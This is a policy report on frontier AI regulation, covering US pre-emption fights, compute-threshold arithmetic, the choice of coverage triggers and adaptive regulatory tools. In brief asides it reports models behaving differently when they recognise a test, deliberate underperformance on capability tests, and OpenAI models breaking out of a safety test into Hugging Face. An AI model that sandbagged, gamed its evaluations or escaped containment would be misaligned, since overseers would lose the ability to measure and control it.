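Supporters of a federal override of state AI laws, which American lawyers call pre-emption, have a reasonable case. A developer releases the same model in all 50 states, and 50 sets of reporting deadlines and definitions would cost money without making anyone safer. But if Congress overrides state laws without passing an equally strong law, it reduces protection. In 2025 the House approved a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened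 to withhold some federal funding. The order could not cancel a state law by itself, because only Congress or a court can do that.

In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan offered a compromise, the draft Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that developers with revenue above $500 million would publish safety frameworks, and states would lose the power to regulate AI model development for three years. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the override specifically targeted laws on model development. The override would still have covered the central parts of S.B. 53 and the RAISE Act.

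The draft lost support because it would override state laws, even among people who liked the rest of it. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because of its effect on state laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", according to ArcaMax. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that industry and labour groups also objected.

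In July Obernolte and Trahan turned the draft's safety provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It added independent audits and incident reports, and was meant to set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, including one with similar duties for developers of advanced AI, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September.

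*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals. None is law, and none would override stronger state laws. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | What a release would require | Backing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Trahan | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards | Trahan; Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version |
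| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Meeting government safety standards | Two Democrats and one Republican in the House |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release, so it would cover internal use, where the EU's research exemption leaves doubt about whether its rules apply. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people, and the Hugging Face incident was roughly of this kind. CAISI, the American testing body, could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require people to stay in control of AI research. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

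They consider the timetable the bill's biggest weakness. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill passed, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed the bill in June 2027, those measures would not apply until December 2028. None of the three proposals has much chance of passing before then. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and unfinished bills lapse with it, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

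The White House is regulating without a statute. Hashim and colleagues say that the MONITOR Act's approval system would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. They also report that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. California and New York had removed that requirement from their laws a year earlier. An administration can impose and reverse requirements faster than a legislature can. A developer that relies on informal approval has no published standard to meet and may have no clear way to appeal.

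### What has changed because of the laws

Some companies have plainly changed their behaviour because of the law. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reports that OpenAI has said it publishes summaries of its training data to comply with the AI Act, and that Microsoft has changed its internal governance and risk management. Anthropic, Google and Meta have announced watermarks or similar tools to identify AI-generated content. Separate transparency rules on AI-generated content prompted these tools, so they provide little evidence about whether a law can reduce catastrophic risks.

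In California it is harder to separate the effect of the law from what companies would have done anyway, because most of the large developers had already promised to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic responded to S.B. 53 by publishing a separate compliance framework and keeping its older safety policy as a voluntary document. That may be legally prudent, but it also means the company's more ambitious promises need not become enforceable. The quarterly summaries on internal use probably give the state new information, though the public does not see them.

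None of the laws can yet be credited with preventing a serious incident. When the break-ins of summer 2026 happened, the EU's duties had applied for almost a year and S.B. 53 for about six months. This counts against the expectation that disclosure rules would make developers contain their models properly. It is weak evidence against frontier laws in general, because the Commission could not yet enforce the EU's rules and California's law does not tell developers how to contain a model.

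Better evidence will also be hard to collect, because the same few companies are subject to all these laws and sell much the same models everywhere. If OpenAI improves its security in 2027, researchers will have no similar unregulated company to compare it with. They may be limited to looking for changes shortly after a duty takes effect, or to comparing companies just above and below the revenue threshold, and very few companies are close to it. Neither method would show whether a law had prevented a catastrophe.

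California's emergency office must publish an anonymised annual summary of the incident reports it receives, starting in January 2027, when the RAISE Act also takes effect. The Commission is due to decide at about the same time whether to open formal investigations, and its decision would give the first indication of how far the research exemption extends. A British government that waits can follow all of this without passing its own law, but it cannot see the developers' replies to the AI Office or their reports to California on internal use. The law keeps these confidential, and they probably contain most of what AISI would want to know.

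## Deciding which models a law covers as capabilities change

Scope is likely to be the first part of a frontier law to go out of date, because a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 training operations covers a different group of models every year. A duty to report serious incidents may still make sense in 2030, however developers build their models by then, but even a well-written duty does little good if it binds the wrong companies.

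### Four possible triggers

A trigger is the fact about a model or company that brings a duty into force. Legislators mostly choose among four.

| Trigger | What it measures | When the answer is known | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used to train the model | Roughly, before training starts | Disputed counting, cheaper methods |
| Tested capability | Scores on tests of dangerous skills | After at least part of the training | Weak tests, and developers who avoid looking |
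| Revenue or research spending | The company's accounts | At the end of the year, or earlier from budgets | Split companies, and developers who need little money |
| Official designation | An official's judgement | When the official decides | Delay, lobbying, arbitrary decisions |

For practical reasons, training compute became the usual measure for deciding which models a law covers. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that compute correlates strongly with capability among models of the same type. It is also fairly easy to define and verify, and a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. Developers have to reserve chips in advance, so they know roughly how much compute a model will use before training it.

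Counting the operations used to train a model is difficult because it is not obvious which ones to include. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether the total should include the compute that generated artificial training data, or a stretch of training that failed and had to be repeated. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 2 × 10^25 to produce its data. The model exceeds California's threshold of 10^26 only if the operations used to produce the data count. The developer will prefer to leave them out, and two states could reach different answers about the same model.

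Outsiders can seldom check how much compute a developer used to train a model. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI estimates training compute from test scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, this method gave 1.5 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it. A regulator who can demand training records doesn't have to rely on such estimates.

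Tested capability is closer to what legislators care about, but it is a poor way to decide who must test. A law meant to make developers test their models can't use the results to determine which developers it covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that this trigger would reward ignorance, because a company that never investigates whether its model could help make a pathogen never learns that the law applies. Test results also depend on the tester's skill and on whether the model behaves normally when a prompt looks like a test.

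Financial measures are attractive because auditors already check company accounts, but research spending is a better one than revenue. California's main duties depend on a developer's revenue, so they would not apply to a start-up that raised $3 billion, spent it all on training and sold nothing.

Designation can cover models that no formula anticipated, and the European Commission can already designate models below its compute threshold. But officials can designate a model only if they know it exists. In the United States, designation may also be open to legal challenge. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses two recent limits on American agencies: courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, and they expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions of major importance. Discretion without criteria is also risky.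 *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complains that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria".

### The arithmetic of a fixed threshold

A fixed compute threshold becomes obsolete because developers keep training larger models, and because better methods and data keep reducing the compute needed for any given capability. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* offers a guess that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold.

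If a quantity changes by a factor of g each year, it takes log 10 ÷ log g years to change tenfold.

| Trend | Yearly factor | Time to change tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used for frontier training rises | 5 (range 4 to 6) | 1.4 years (1.3 to 1.7) |
| Compute needed for a fixed capability falls | 10 (range 2 to 50) | 1 year (0.6 to 3.3) |
| Cost of frontier training rises | 3.5 | 1.8 years |

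If Parliament set a line ten times above today's largest model, developers would cross it in about 17 months, roughly the time the earlier worked example allowed for passing a law. If the line were ten times below that model, then in about a year a developer could match the model's capability while staying under the line.

These two problems call for opposite changes to the threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) concludes that regulators must either cope with a large number of covered models or raise the threshold over time. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that the threshold must fall if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it. Each is right about the problem it describes. On the central estimates, the largest model a year from now will use 5 times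 as much compute as today's largest, while a model as capable as today's largest will need only a tenth of the compute that today's uses. The two models will then be 50 times apart in compute, so no single threshold can stay close to both.

Whether to raise or lower the compute threshold therefore depends on the purpose of the law. Legislators who want early warning of new abilities should raise it as the largest models grow, while those who want to control a known danger, such as competent help with a biological weapon, have to lower it as that ability takes less compute to produce. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations. If the compute needed to match a model falls tenfold each year, an equally capable model would have needed less than the EU's threshold of 10^25 about four months later. If it falls twofold, that would have taken about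 thirteen months.

How fast compute requirements fall is very uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3 times a year from the falling cost of running open models, and at that rate a tenfold fall would take 2.1 years. MIRI, a research institute that favours strict limits on AI, reaches the much higher figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* by looking for the model that needs the least compute to match each level of capability. Such methods are fragile because they often fit a trend to only a handful of models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that a careless version could give an estimated improvement of 5^12 times a year, which is more than 200 million.

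Small developers may also gain less than the average suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If most improvements work like this, developers with few chips will get smaller savings than developers with many, and models trained with less compute than a low threshold will take longer to gain dangerous capabilities. But these experiments were tiny by frontier standards, so applying the results to modern models requires a large extrapolation.

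The growth of frontier compute is better documented, but it could slow. According to Epoch AI, training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year and will reach nine months, the longest that makes economic sense, in about 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer, compute growth would fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6, and developers would take 1.8 years to increase compute tenfold instead of 1.4.

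A legislator also needs to know how much computation went into training today's largest model. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, as the largest known training run. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031*, estimates that the largest models of 2026, probably including Anthropic's Mythos 5, used about 1.3 × 10^27. The largest training run would reach a threshold of 5 × 10^27 in 17 months if Epoch AI's figure is the right starting point, but in ten if the LessWrong estimate is.

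### Forecast and actual numbers of models

In May 2025 Epoch AI forecast how many notable models would pass 10^26 operations, using three scenarios for investment and competition.

| Scenario | Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 |

According to a forecast made in the same year, there is a 90% chance that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 training operations by the end of 2028.

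CSIS counted three models above 10^26 in May 2026, well short of even the conservative scenario for January 2027. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25, which stops at mid-2025, has 33 entries and another 22 that might belong on it. Only nine of the 33 estimates are labelled high-precision. CSIS's count of about fifteen models between 10^25 and 10^26 is lower, presumably because it left out many of the doubtful ones.

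Some of the shortfall above 10^26 operations may only reflect companies' growing secrecy, but developers also needed their chips for other work. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an Epoch AI researcher's estimate that a training run of 10^27 operations would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company needed them to serve customers and run experiments. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won’t* explains that OpenAI concentrated on post-training, the later stage that refines a model's behaviour and reasoning. A company's newer and better model can therefore score lower than its predecessor on training compute, the measure the law uses.

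The low count weakens the objection that a fixed threshold will soon cover more ordinary models than regulators can handle. But it does not show that compute is a good measure of danger, because models became much more capable during the same period.

### Capability that the threshold misses

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, worked through a problem before answering, and did better when it had more time. The extra time uses more inference compute, the computing power used while a model runs. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite an OpenAI researcher who compared the gain to a 100,000-fold improvement in efficiency. The researcher was promoting the method, but whatever the exact gain, it is hard to decide from training compute alone which models a law should cover. The same model may be harmless when a user spends a pound on a task and dangerous when he spends ten thousand, and its training compute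 is the same in both cases.

Distillation lets a developer train a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities using only 3% of its training compute. If a developer could do the same with a model trained on 3 × 10^26 operations, the copy would need 9 × 10^24 operations and fall below both the EU and Californian thresholds. DistilBERT was a small model with simple tasks, so the ratio may be less favourable for the most advanced models. A law could add the larger model's compute to the smaller model's total. That would work when a company distils its own model, but a company that trains on the outputs of a rival's model may not know how much compute the rival used.

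Open-weight release creates a different gap, because anyone who downloads a model can modify it with very little further compute, and the modified version may never trigger the law on its own. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that frontier capabilities were likely to be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year, through open models that run on a personal computer. *The Closing Window* describes an extreme case. If someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics chip, governments probably could not control such models through compute at all.

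Caputo (2025) saw increasing evidence that developers were relying less on ever-larger pretraining runs, a shift with serious consequences for rules that assume such reliance. Later evidence suggests a weaker conclusion. Large training runs still matter, and a company that conducts one is almost certainly a frontier developer, but it is much less safe to assume that a company that does not conduct one is harmless. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes compute as an initial filter, which is sensible if other triggers can catch what it misses.

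### The UK's dynamic thresholds

In its February 2024 response, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology proposed "dynamic thresholds" that could respond quickly to advances in AI. Officials could base the initial thresholds on forecasts of capability, using training compute and benchmarks in areas where high capability might mean high risk. The department thought that together, these measures could predict capabilities "reasonably well" for now. It also asked what a "compound threshold" would look like, but left the answer to later work.

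A forecast can bring a developer under the law before it finishes a dangerous model, while there is still time to secure the weights and prepare tests. But this approach depends on someone forecasting correctly.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, scored 18 months of forecasts against what happened. He found that superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events) and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

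| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes with 80% reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
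| First solution of a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Suppose the UK had adopted its proposal in August 2025, when Todd made the FrontierMath forecast, and that the test measured a dangerous skill. Suppose also that officials had decided duties should begin when the best model was expected to reach 32%, and had chosen the end of 2026 after consulting Todd, who expected faster progress than most. The best model would have passed that score at least a year before the duties began.

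Todd's explanation for his errors is useful to anyone designing such a system. He didn't know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often predicted something between the old trend and the new one. He also overlooked that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can be as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. An official watching for danger could easily dismiss the smaller rise as noise. Todd says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025, which supports the "dynamic" part of the British idea. Frequent revision would have reduced the error, though not in time for the first deadline.

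Some forecasts were accurate or too high. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario of very rapid progress, a figure later revised to about 75%. Forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output by now. Epoch AI's forecast of the number of models above 10^26 FLOP looks too high. Taken together, these results are a problem for a threshold based on compute, because forecasters overestimated how many very large models there would be and underestimated what models could do.

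A forecast is still useful for deciding when to prepare, but the law should not depend on it alone. If duties began on the forecast date or when a model first reached the score, whichever came sooner, a forecast that was a year too late would reduce the time to prepare but would not leave models uncovered for that year.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these difficulties by regulating companies rather than individual models. Their example law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. OpenAI was projected to spend about $9 billion on computing for research and development in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so the leading developers would know they were covered.

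They mainly argue that many dangers do not come from any single model. A company might fail to protect a secret training method from a foreign government, or hire an employee who sabotages its safety systems. It might own a highly capable agent with no knowledge of pathogens and a weaker model with that knowledge, and the danger might arise only when someone connects them. The Medicare breach supports this argument, since it depended on how OpenAI was running an internal agent as well as on what the underlying model could do. A company-wide duty could cover how a company runs its agents, regardless of the model's training compute.

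It would also spare legislators from having to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly retrain, combine and adjust their systems, so a law that requires a report on each new model is likely to cause disputes about which changes count. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead require reports at regular intervals, and before any major decision likely to add substantial capability or risk. They compare this with banking, where a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky.

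One objection is that companies could divide their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few developers. This is convincing for OpenAI or Google, whose finances are closely watched, but a British regulator might find it harder to find out what a private Chinese developer had spent.

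Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously the objection that dangerous models may come from companies far below the threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year and chips give 1.49 times as much performance per dollar each year, as Epoch AI reports, a model that costs $1 billion to train today could be matched for about $67 million a year later. If the compute falls only twofold, the low estimate, matching it would cost about $340 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan believe the largest developers would need special rules even then, because new kinds of danger would appear there first. For the remaining risks, they admit, "we do not have any very good answer", though they recommend investing heavily in making essential infrastructure more resilient.

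Their trigger does not remove the problem of definition either. The sample text applies to research aimed at models with reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", and a company spending near $1 billion could dispute which projects qualify. The dollar figure will also need revision as frontier training costs more. They claim only that it will need revision less often than a technical measure, which seems right because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the list of leading models.

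### A combined trigger

How a law combines its triggers matters as much as where it sets the thresholds. California joins its compute and revenue tests with "and", which keeps the law narrow but lets a developer avoid the main duties by falling below either threshold. Joining them with "or" would cover more developers, including some that pose little risk.

One workable design would use different triggers for different purposes. A company would have basic duties, such as registering, securing its models and reporting incidents, if it spent more than $1 billion a year on frontier research or had trained a model above a compute threshold. It would also have to test any model likely to add substantial capability, whatever the model's size, before release or major internal use. The law would cover any other developer whose model reached a listed score on a test of dangerous skills, run within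 a stated limit on inference compute. A regulator could designate more models or exempt harmless ones, using published criteria and giving reasons that the developer could challenge.

The compute threshold in this design could be relative, covering any model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest known training run. In Epoch AI's median scenario, 11 such models appear in 2030, compared with a total of 235 above a fixed threshold of 10^26. A relative threshold would stop covering older models even though they were as capable as ever, so the capability test would be needed to keep the dangerous ones covered.

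The following table applies the triggers to four invented developers.

| Developer | Above 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million | Research spending above $1 billion | Dangerous test score or designation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large company releasing a small reasoning model | No | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
| A start-up with $3 billion from investors and nothing to sell | Yes | No | Yes | Possibly |
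| A small firm that distils a model with dangerous skills | No | No | No | Yes, if someone tests it |
| A large hospital supplier training only an X-ray program | No | Yes | No | No |

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have CAISI, the American testing body, develop a dynamic definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks, in consultation with industry. That would keep the last column up to date, but it alone would not identify the small firm in the third row. The firm has little reason to test its model for dangerous skills, and the regulator may not know the firm exists. To find it, a body such as AISI would have to test popular models routinely, including ones too small to meet any other threshold.

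## Changing the duties without passing a new law

If AISI finds a dangerous skill in a small firm's model, someone still has to turn that finding into a legal duty for the firm. Such duties will usually come late if each one needs a new Act. Adaptive regulation lets officials change the duties under a law that Parliament has already passed.

| Tool | What sets off a change | Who decides | How long it takes | How it tends to fail |
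|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad duty with a code of practice | New methods or new problems | A regulator, after consultation | About a year | Companies comply only on paper |
| Secondary legislation | A minister's decision | Ministers, with a limited vote in Parliament | Two weeks to 17 months | Little scrutiny, or a power nobody uses |
| Scheduled review | A date | A regulator | Three to seven years for US air quality | Missed deadlines |
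| Expiry clause | A date | Parliament | Fixed in the Act | Routine renewal, or accidental lapse |
| Test trigger | A result | Whoever runs the test | Minutes to days | Companies change their behaviour near the line |
| Supervised trial | The trial's results | A regulator | About six months in British finance | The trial is unlike real use, or leaks |
| Licensed private verifier | An audit | A private firm that the government licenses | Usually yearly | The verifier pleases its client |
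| Limit on the pace of scaling | Evidence about safety | A regulator | Six months in the nearest precedent | Nobody can measure the scale |

### Codes and secondary legislation

A broad duty states an aim, and a code explains how to meet it. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, the British safety regulator can approve a code of practice with a minister's consent. An employer may depart from the code, but if prosecuted, it must show that it met the duty another way. The regulator can rewrite the code without any change to the Act.

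Writing a code takes time. The EU published its code for general-purpose models 11 months after the AI Act entered into force. Britain's Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023. The regulator, Ofcom, began consulting on its first codes the next month, but companies' duties on illegal content did not become enforceable until March 2025.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on how companies try to build AI responsibly, finds that practitioners often think AI rules are too abstract to apply. A code can fix that, but the review also warns of "symbolic compliance", in which a company adopts the right documents and committees without reducing any risk. A detailed code may encourage this because a checklist is easy to complete. A regulator can guard against it by testing the model as well as reading the paperwork.

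Secondary legislation can go further than a code and create a new duty, but its speed varies widely. The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 lets ministers set security requirements for internet-connected products such as doorbells and baby monitors. Ministers made the first regulations 282 days after the Act passed and gave manufacturers another 228 days to comply. Drug law has a much faster procedure. Since 2011 the home secretary has been able to ban a new drug for up to a year on expert advice, with Parliament voting afterwards. The first such ban, on the ketamine substitute methoxetamine, took effect in April 2012, about two weeks after the advisers recommended it.

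The European Commission can change the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act without a new law, but the European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and can extend that period by another three.

### Scheduled reviews

Governments often promise to revisit their rules. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, studied how often American agencies follow through. They looked for programmes with both a prior commitment to reconsider a policy and an organised effort to produce new facts in time for the decision. They gathered 32 candidates from official reports and interviews, but only five qualified. Six of the rejected candidates were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any of those reviews had happened. Other agencies changed rules without studying their effects, or studied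 the effects but left the rules as they were.

The air quality programme is the most developed of the five. Since 1980 the Clean Air Act has required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits on six common pollutants every five years. Agency scientists summarise the research and an outside committee checks the summary before policy officials consider a new limit. Congress also paid for a ten-year research programme on airborne particles, timed to inform the reviews. Early rules dealt with visible smoke. When studies showed that smaller particles did more harm, the EPA switched its limits to particles under 10 micrometres across and later added a limit for those under 2.5.

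McCray and colleagues point out that once people regard a decision as permanent, they have little reason to pay for research that might show it was wrong. A scheduled review creates a demand for evidence. A government that wants to learn before committing itself may therefore learn more by passing a modest rule with a review attached than by waiting.

But the EPA has missed its deadlines for decades. Esworthy's *Air Quality* (2015) reports that the agency completed a review of particles in 2006 and did not publish the next revision until January 2013, partly in response to a court order. *NAAQS* (2026), a survey by the law firm Jenner & Block, found that reviews for five of the six pollutants were overdue in April 2026. The EPA had last reviewed carbon monoxide in 2011. The deadlines depend on someone suing to enforce them, and environmental groups, which used to do so, have stopped because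 they expect the current administration to reach a conclusion they would dislike.

The EPA can also revise a limit between scheduled reviews. In 2021 it decided to reconsider its limit on fine particles, and in March 2024 it lowered the limit from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. After the 2024 election, the agency asked a federal court to strike down its own rule. The court refused in June 2026, holding that such a revision does not need a full review because requiring one would stop the agency from responding promptly to new science (Vargas, 2026). In August, business groups and 25 states asked the Supreme Court to hear the case (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). Even this quicker route has taken five years so far, and the litigation is not over.

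A five-year review cycle would be too slow for frontier AI. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest models at the end of a cycle will use about 3,000 times as much as those at the start. A frontier law would need a review at least once a year, a power to change the duties between reviews, and a default that takes effect automatically if a review is late.

### Learning from accidents

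The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and recommends changes, but it cannot make rules, which is the job of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The board was part of the Department of Transportation until 1975. Congress made it independent after cargo doors on DC-10 airliners failed in flight and critics said that the FAA and the manufacturer had resisted the board's advice on the doors. McCray and colleagues found the same separation in all five of their cases, with one body assessing the evidence and a different one deciding whether to change the rule.

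The FAA does not have to adopt an NTSB recommendation, but it must reply formally and give its reasons. This mild pressure works fairly well. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009), recipients accepted 80% to 83% of its recommendations every year from 1988 to 2008.

Acceptance can be slow, however. In 2018 the board recommended that cockpit voice recorders keep the last 25 hours of sound instead of two, because crews and ground staff kept recording over the evidence. The FAA didn't issue the rule until February 2026, and it applies only to newly built aircraft (NTSB's *Recommendations Spotlight Archive*). In January 2025 a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The causes listed by the NTSB included the FAA's failure to act on earlier recommendations, one of which concerned equipment that shows pilots the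 aircraft around them.

Like the NTSB, AISI investigates and does not regulate, but no British body has a duty to respond to its findings. A law could require a regulator to respond publicly to each serious AISI finding within, say, 30 days, and to give a date for any action it agrees to take. The GAO, which audits for Congress, asked the FAA for target dates of this kind (GAO 1996).

### Expiry clauses

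A law with an expiry clause, also called a sunset clause, ends on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, argues that such laws suit new and poorly understood risks because legislators decide again when they know more. If they overreacted out of fear after a disaster, they can let the law expire. Companies also have a reason to be honest when the law is first debated, because legislators can punish them for misleading claims when they return to lobby over its renewal.

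Gersen concedes that legislators may take less care over a law they think is temporary. Renewing a law that was right to begin with also takes effort and gives its opponents an extra chance to end it. Kysar (2011) rejects the main claim that expiry clauses tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

The record is closer to Kysar's view. In November 1974, eight days after bombs killed 21 people in Birmingham, Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act. Its powers were meant to last six months, but repeated renewal and re-enactment kept them in force until 2001. In 2002 Congress agreed to share insurers' losses from terrorism for three years, although by then the market had largely recovered from the September 11 attacks. It has extended the scheme at least four times. Congress also renewed most of the expiring parts of the Patriot Act in March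 2006.

Some laws do expire, as the US ban on certain assault weapons did in 2004 after ten years. In June 2026 Congress failed to renew Section 702, which lets the US government collect foreign intelligence without a warrant. The reasons had little to do with whether the power was useful. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reports that Democrats objected to the president's choice of intelligence chief, and Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) blames the president's attempt to tie the renewal to a voting bill. An expiry date means legislators must act again to keep a law, but they may bargain over something unrelated to it.

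*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that whether legislators renew a temporary law depends mainly on how much the key ones dislike the permanent law that would apply without it. Developers who opposed a frontier law would only need to block its renewal if its expiry left no duties at all, but they would campaign for renewal if expiry left a stricter rule, such as official approval for every release. Drafters should therefore choose what applies after expiry as carefully as they choose the expiry date. For frontier AI, it probably makes more sense to put short expiry dates on individual emergency orders than on the whole statute, because the government would be unable to check what models can do if its power to demand tests lapsed.

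### Triggers, trials, verifiers and limits on scaling

Stock exchanges have used automatic triggers for decades. If the main index of American shares falls 7% in a day, trading stops for 15 minutes. This happened four times in March 2020. China introduced a similar system in January 2016 and abandoned it after four trading days. Trading paused when prices fell 5% and closed for the day at 7%, so once prices began to fall, investors seem to have rushed to sell before they were locked in.

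A developer could also try to avoid triggering a duty by testing its model half-heartedly or training it to do badly on the listed test. A trigger is therefore more reliable if a government body runs the test, keeps some of the tasks secret and uses several measures. These steps do not fully deal with a model that recognises on its own that it is being tested.

A supervised trial, often called a sandbox, lets a company try a product on a limited number of customers while a regulator watches. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened one in 2016, and its trials typically last about six months. Cornelli and colleagues, in *Inside the regulatory sandbox* (2020), found that companies raised about 15% more capital after entering. This finding shows a benefit to the companies, but not whether customers were safer.

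Medicine has a version that puts more emphasis on evidence. *Lessons of the Past* (Oye, 2016) describes adaptive licensing, in which a regulator approves a drug earlier but only for the patients who stand to gain most. The regulator follows them through registries and health records, then widens or narrows the licence. A frontier model could similarly go to a few hundred vetted security firms before it goes to the public. But a limited trial is safe only if the model stays contained, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face from inside a safety test. Limited trials are also impossible for an open-weight model once its developer has published it.

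Two of the bills before Congress would rely on independent verification organisations. The government would license these private firms, and they could update their tests without waiting for new regulations. But a verifier paid by the company it checks has a reason to be lenient.

There is good evidence that this can be fixed. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where the law required private pollution audits. Normally each plant chose and paid its auditor. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had other inspectors repeat some measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution. Measuring smoke is much easier than judging a model, and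 random assignment would be hard to do in a market with five customers. Still, a regulator could copy the common fund and the repeat tests.

The last tool is a limit on how fast developers may scale up their models. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a regulator raises the limit as good evidence arrives. No country has tried this with AI, and the nearest precedent is probably the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In 1987 its members agreed to halve their production of the main chemicals by the end of the century. As the evidence showed worse damage, they chose a complete phase-out by 2000, then brought it forward to 1996 for rich countries. Under the treaty, such adjustments bind every member six months after formal notice, without new ratification. But the chemicals came from a few factories that could count their output in tonnes, and regulators have no comparable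 unit for the capability of an AI model.

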